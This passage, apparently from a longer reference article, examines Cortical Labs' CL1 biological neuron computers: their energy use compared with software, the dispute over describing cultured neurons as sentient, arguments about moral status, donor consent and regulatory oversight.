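According to Edwards, the company says that groups of neurons specialised without being taught to. But she also writes that the researchers divided the work between specialist groups, so it is unclear how much of the specialisation they designed. To show that linking the units matters, the company would need to compare HIVE with the same units working separately, with their answers combined by vote. The gain in reliability is useful either way, because single cultures vary from day to day.

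### Energy use

Cortical Labs says on its website that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data" to master complex tasks. The usual argument for the energy claim is that the brain itself is efficient. Feng Guo, who works on organoid computing at Indiana University Bloomington, told Scientific American that the brain runs on 20 watts and that silicon would need at least a million times as much for similar computing power. But a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 430,000 times as many as a typical CL1, and nobody has shown that a small culture has a proportional share of the whole brain's abilities.

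Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. This roughly agrees with the company's figure, reported by IT Brief Australia, of 0.6 kilowatts for a rack of 20, or 30 watts per unit. Some press coverage gave 850 to 1,000 watts, which is almost certainly the figure for a full rack. dev.ua puts a rack at 30 units, so each would draw 28 to 33 watts.

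A single CL1 uses more power than a whole human brain, which Zhou and colleagues put at 10 to 20 watts. Nearly all of the CL1's power goes to pumps, temperature control and electronics. If its 200,000 neurons use energy at the average rate for neurons in a brain, they need about 20 to 50 millionths of a watt, and the CL1 uses at least several hundred thousand times as much.

In the navigation task, the 12 best settings used 2 to 4 seconds of stimulation per step and feedback lasting twice as long, so each step took 6 to 12 seconds. At 22.7 watts, that is 136 to 272 joules per step, or about 20,000 to 41,000 joules for 150 steps, not counting rests. The DQN had eight hidden units and, if it received only the sensor reading, 43 parameters, so a laptop drawing 30 watts could probably finish the same 150 steps of training within a second or so, using a few tens of joules. On these rough figures,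 the CL1 used at least several hundred times as much energy as the laptop would.

The claim fails for this task even if the box's energy use is left out. The cells would use roughly 100 to 600 millionths of a joule per step, while the DQN's arithmetic, perhaps a few thousand operations per step, should take a modern processor only a few millionths. The cells use more energy because, although they need little power, they need it for many seconds.

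Zhou and colleagues note that a workstation with a graphics processor may draw about 600 watts, but a network this small can be trained without one. They caution that direct comparisons are premature because nobody yet knows how to measure a culture's computation. Their power figures exclude the roughly 90 days of growing and maturing the neurons before testing.

Cultures could save energy if they learned to do much harder tasks, since the pumps and heaters would draw about the same power. They would have to match software that uses more than 136 to 272 joules for each of those steps.

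## Sentience, moral status and consent

The title of the Pong paper says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They set two conditions, quoted in *Playing Brains* (2023), an ethical analysis of DishBrain by Milford, Shaw and Starke. The system must learn how the world affects its internal states and how those states affect the world, and it must infer from its sensory input when to act in a particular way.

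In ethics, "sentience" usually means the capacity for felt experience, such as pain, which this definition leaves out. The definition is also broad. The DQN that competed with the cultures at Pong arguably meets both conditions, because it learned how its moves changed the game and chose later moves accordingly.

Even people can respond to things without consciously experiencing them. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they report not seeing, a condition called blindsight. Kagan and his co-authors use this example to distinguish sentience, as they define it, from consciousness.

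### The dispute over the word

In March 2023, thirty researchers objected to the Pong study in *Neuron*, the journal that had published it. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that the study had triggered positive media coverage and "a widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". An outside expert had already told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the dishes showed simple circuit responses, "not SciFi style intelligence".

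Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, rejecting the charges that they had oversold their work and used unsupported terms. They said they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", with a plain technical meaning like that of "surprise" in the free energy principle. They accepted that they had left out some earlier research and attributed this to lack of space.

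The comparison with "surprise" isn't convincing, because readers who see "surprise" next to an equation can tell that it is a technical term, whereas "sentience" appeared in a title, without a definition. By their own account, the researchers added a clear definition only in the peer-reviewed version, after comments on a 2021 preprint that already had "sentience" in its title. The company's publicity didn't play down the claim either. Milford and colleagues quote a 2021 post in which Cortical Labs called its creation "an entirely new mode of being".

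In their reply, Kagan and colleagues recommended that papers include glossaries. A year later, in *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) decided that glossaries would burden readers and called for an agreed vocabulary instead. Two of the 17 authors work for Cortical Labs, whose website hosts the sign-up page.

One proposal for defining contested terms uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Language models would supply a starting point, and a weighted vote would settle any terms still in dispute. Writers would also flag whether they were using a word empirically, for something measurable such as learning, or "qualitatively", for something like phenomenal consciousness (felt experience).

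Such a flag would have prevented much of the confusion over the 2022 title. It could not show whether a culture feels anything, because nobody has a robust measure of phenomenal consciousness, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Arguments about moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. One argument for giving neuron cultures the benefit of the doubt is that the cells are human. Milford and colleagues take three criteria from the Warnock Committee, which advised on embryo research in Britain: human origin, the potential to feel pain, and the potential to become an individual human. They think DishBrain arguably meets the first two.

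The neurons' human origin is not a strong reason by itself to give them moral status, since the kidney cells used as a control in the Pong experiment were also human. On pain, Milford and colleagues rely on the culture's ability to receive stimulation and respond appropriately. That ability is not enough to show that the culture feels anything, because people with blindsight can respond appropriately to objects they report not seeing.

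A better argument is based on the neurons themselves. The philosopher Matthew Owen told Undark (2025) that brain organoids are far more likely than AI to become conscious, because they have more in common with the brain networks we already know correspond to consciousness. By the same reasoning, a culture on a chip is more likely to be conscious than a program that plays Pong equally well, though this doesn't show how likely it is.

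The worry grows as the technology develops. Milford and colleagues accept that DishBrain may not be conscious but think that later versions "very possibly may be". HIVE's linked machines already hold about 3 million neurons in total, and Cortical Labs has written about moving to organoids.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to sentience. A single CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly, which has about 140,000, and the human cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness. How the neurons are arranged matters more, and linking machines doesn't give any of the cultures more internal structure. Organoids would be a bigger step because they have more of that structure.

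Even organoids may fall well short of sentience. *Neural Organoids*, a critical review of the case for organoid sentience, points out that current cortical organoids lack nociceptors (the nerve endings that detect injury), the ability to integrate different senses, and a repertoire of behaviour. The CL1's cultures are flatter and simpler than organoids, although the closed loop gives them an input and a very limited form of behaviour.

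People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, so a lack of nociceptors doesn't rule out every unpleasant feeling. But they have a whole brain in which that pain can arise, and a layer of cortical cells has no comparable circuits.

### What theories of consciousness imply

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, applied four kinds of theory to DishBrain, and only one of them gave it a realistic chance of being conscious:

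| Theory | What consciousness requires | What they found in DishBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information shared among many systems, such as memory, attention and evaluation | No long-term memory or value system |
| Recurrent processing | Sustained feedback between lower and higher sensory areas | No cortical layers or higher areas |
| Higher-order theories | Awareness of one's own mental states | Too simple for self-awareness |
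| Integrated information | Integrated information, Φ, above zero | Possibly conscious |

Φ measures, roughly, how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Montoya and Montoya inferred a high value from the cells' firing and improvement at the game, without calculating it. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a thousand unconnected neurons could fire rapidly while integrating nothing. The cells in a culture are connected, so Φ is probably above zero, but under the theory even very simple systems have some consciousness. A value just above zero would therefore be little help in judging whether a culture has interests worth protecting.

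Clinical measures of consciousness don't transfer well to neuron cultures. To calculate the perturbational complexity index, for example, doctors stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. Milford and colleagues doubt that a culture is large enough to score highly, and add that nobody would know how to interpret the score.

Criticality, in which neural activity sits on the boundary between order and disorder, is another proposed marker of consciousness. Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues note in *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* that cultures playing Pong come close to this state. They conclude that criticality can't by itself be a marker of consciousness, since it appears in such simple systems. They may well be right, but their argument assumes that the cultures aren't conscious, so it can't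 be evidence that they aren't.

They also write that there is no evidence that simple cultures can have morally relevant traits. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there is no accepted test for such traits. A stronger reason to doubt that the cultures have them is that most of the leading theories require structures that a flat culture doesn't have.

### Could the noise be unpleasant?

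According to Cortical Labs, the cells learn by changing their activity to avoid the random stimulation that follows a miss. Avoidance is one of the usual signs of suffering in animals.

Kagan rejects the inference. He told Scientific American that asking whether the neurons like Doom is like asking, "Does a computer like or dislike the reward function" of a reinforcement learning model. A program can adjust itself to increase its reward without wanting anything, so a system can learn from feedback without liking or disliking it.

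The comparison shows that avoidance isn't sufficient for suffering, but the culture might still feel something, because neurons may have a property that software lacks. Cortical Labs advertises its machine as "Artificial Actual Intelligence", so the company can't easily dismiss that possibility.

Milford and colleagues argue the opposite, using the company's own theory, the free energy principle. Karl Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have worked together on a theory of consciousness based on this principle. In Solms's version, rising uncertainty "is felt as unpleasure". If that applied to the neurons in the dish, the random noise designed to raise their uncertainty would be unpleasant to them.

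The argument needs several further steps. Solms and Friston don't think every system that makes predictions is conscious. Solms also links unpleasant feelings to deviation from a homeostatic settling point, a state such as normal body temperature that an organism must maintain to stay alive. In a CL1, pumps and heaters maintain most of these conditions, and a burst of noise in a game doesn't obviously threaten anything the culture regulates for itself.

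Milford and colleagues then consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself so that the experience is its own, have preferences that events can frustrate, and be unable to distance itself from the resulting bad state. Milford and colleagues find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but they find nothing in its makers' theory that rules it out.

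The experiments had no control for the timing of the noise, so they don't establish that the cultures avoid it. The improvement also didn't last from one day to the next, whereas an animal often keeps avoiding something that hurt it. The observed behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of suffering.

### A proposed test for agency

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), including the ethicist Julian Savulescu, argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour is a misleading guide to agency (roughly, the capacity to act towards goals). They propose looking instead at how a system transforms its input.

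In their scheme, a Class I system reacts without memory, like a simple thermostat. A Class II system has a memory but follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Here *I* is the input, *R* is the response, *T* is the rule that turns the input into the response, and *ε* is random error. *G* updates *T* after each response. Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III is not enough.

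The bar for Class III is low. The paper's examples include recurrent neural networks, a common kind of AI software, and a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to its input. A neuron culture whose connections change with activity would presumably qualify, but so would many things that nobody worries about.

The classification also depends on where an observer draws the line between memory and rule, although Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of the system. *G* stays fixed while *T* changes, so if *T* counts as part of the system's memory, the same equations describe a system with a larger memory and a fixed rule, which belongs in Class II.

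They say that even a high level of agency is not equivalent to moral status, which in their view arises only with conscious agency. Their earlier paper, *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023), quotes Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?" A being that could suffer but not act would matter on Bentham's view but might not on the newer, more demanding one.

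Cortical Labs has a commercial interest in where this line is drawn. Kagan works for the company and in earlier papers has declared shares in it and related patents. Another co-author, Adeel Razi, worked on the Pong study. Savulescu and Brian Earp belong to the medical school in Singapore that helped to set up the rack of CL1s. These ties are a reason to want independent researchers to test the cultures, though they don't make the argument wrong.

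### What donors agreed to

The interests of the cell donors are much less speculative. Kagan told Scientific American that one small sample can produce "an indefinite supply of neural cells", so a single donation could still be supplying machines years later, when the donor may have forgotten about it.

He told New Atlas, in *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, that the company can generate cells "from a consenting donor". The newborns whose cells were used in the Pong experiment couldn't consent, so their parents presumably did. The terms of consent matter. *FACT SHEET Ethics Committees*, from the stem cell line registry hPSCreg, advises that any restrictions in the consent form apply for as long as the research continues. It also warns that the cells carry genetic information that can reveal disease risks and family relationships.

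Many donors give broad consent, which allows future studies that nobody has planned. Nita Farahany, a law and ethics expert at Duke University, discusses its shortcomings in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*. For example, an academic project may lead to commercial applications that the donor would not be comfortable with.

Broad consent is harder to rely on for commercial computing than for most research, because customers choose the uses. People have already connected the company's cultures to a shooting game and a trading system, and New Atlas mentions military funding for DishBrain. A donor who agreed to medical research might reasonably object to any of these, and consent to "research" may not cover them. A form that explicitly allowed commercial computing would be a much firmer basis for such uses.

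If a culture could suffer, even a perfect consent form wouldn't be enough, because donors can't consent to suffering on behalf of another being.

Donors may have little claim on profits from their cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a patient did not own the cells that researchers had turned into a patented cell line, although the doctor should have disclosed his own financial interest. Laws differ elsewhere, but a donor who wants a share of the profits should have a written agreement.

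In their 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues say that donors should be well informed and "able to negotiate compensation". But paying donors could make their cell lines unacceptable to some institutions. UC Irvine's checklist for accepting stem cell lines, for example, includes the condition that donors "did not receive valuable compensation". Such rules are usually meant to stop money from pressuring people into donating, but they also mean that a company can profit from a cell line when the donor can't.

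### Who oversees a computer made of neurons

Oversight of this work comes mainly through research institutions. The Pong team followed Australia's national codes for human and animal research and obtained approval from their institutions. Milford and colleagues call the team's ethics statement "surprisingly short". In its 2021 guidelines, which many institutions follow, the International Society for Stem Cell Research concluded that there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify specialised review. A flat culture would raise even less concern under that reasoning.

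A university that buys a CL1 will probably have a committee to check where the cells came from. Someone who rents a culture through a web browser may never deal with such a committee, so in practice the company decides what users may do. Cortical Labs says on its website that it has made the technology "available to anyone".

The company says it follows "anticipatory governance", which means trying to identify benefits and risks early and steering the technology accordingly. Kagan told New Atlas that people should first agree on the language, then find reliable markers of consciousness, and only then decide what is permissible. He thinks it very unlikely that the cultures will become conscious, but said that testing on them might still be justified if it led to a cure for a disease such as dementia, just as people justify tests on animals.

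He also said that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". That lack of understanding is a reason not to set a threshold for consciousness now, but it doesn't justify delaying rules on consent, record-keeping or permitted uses, which don't depend on understanding consciousness.

Kagan says that some of his co-authors on the 2023 paper had earlier called for a ban on this line of research. The company deserves credit for bringing in critics, although doing so leaves fewer critics who are independent of it. Milford and colleagues remain more cautious. They want strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the applications and the length of experiments until there is some consensus on how to measure consciousness and how much suffering is acceptable, but they do not call for a moratorium on all related research.

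In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California. The meeting built on a *Science* paper that called for sustained international coordination on oversight. The Dana Foundation's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), lists "experimental biocomputing" among the uses of organoids and warns that advances in the field raise questions that current oversight systems aren't equipped to address.

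In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, has recommended guidance for both private companies and public research. The guidance would identify features of a model that may indicate sentience, and set out good practice on consent for long-term storage and future uses. The recommendation covers neural organoids "and similar models". This wording matters for the CL1 because rules written only for three-dimensional organoids would not cover its flat cultures. The council is now leading an alliance to write best-practice guidance for the UK, according to its announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Such guidance would not legally bind Cortical Labs, which is based in Melbourne, but British universities could make following it a condition of using the company's machines.
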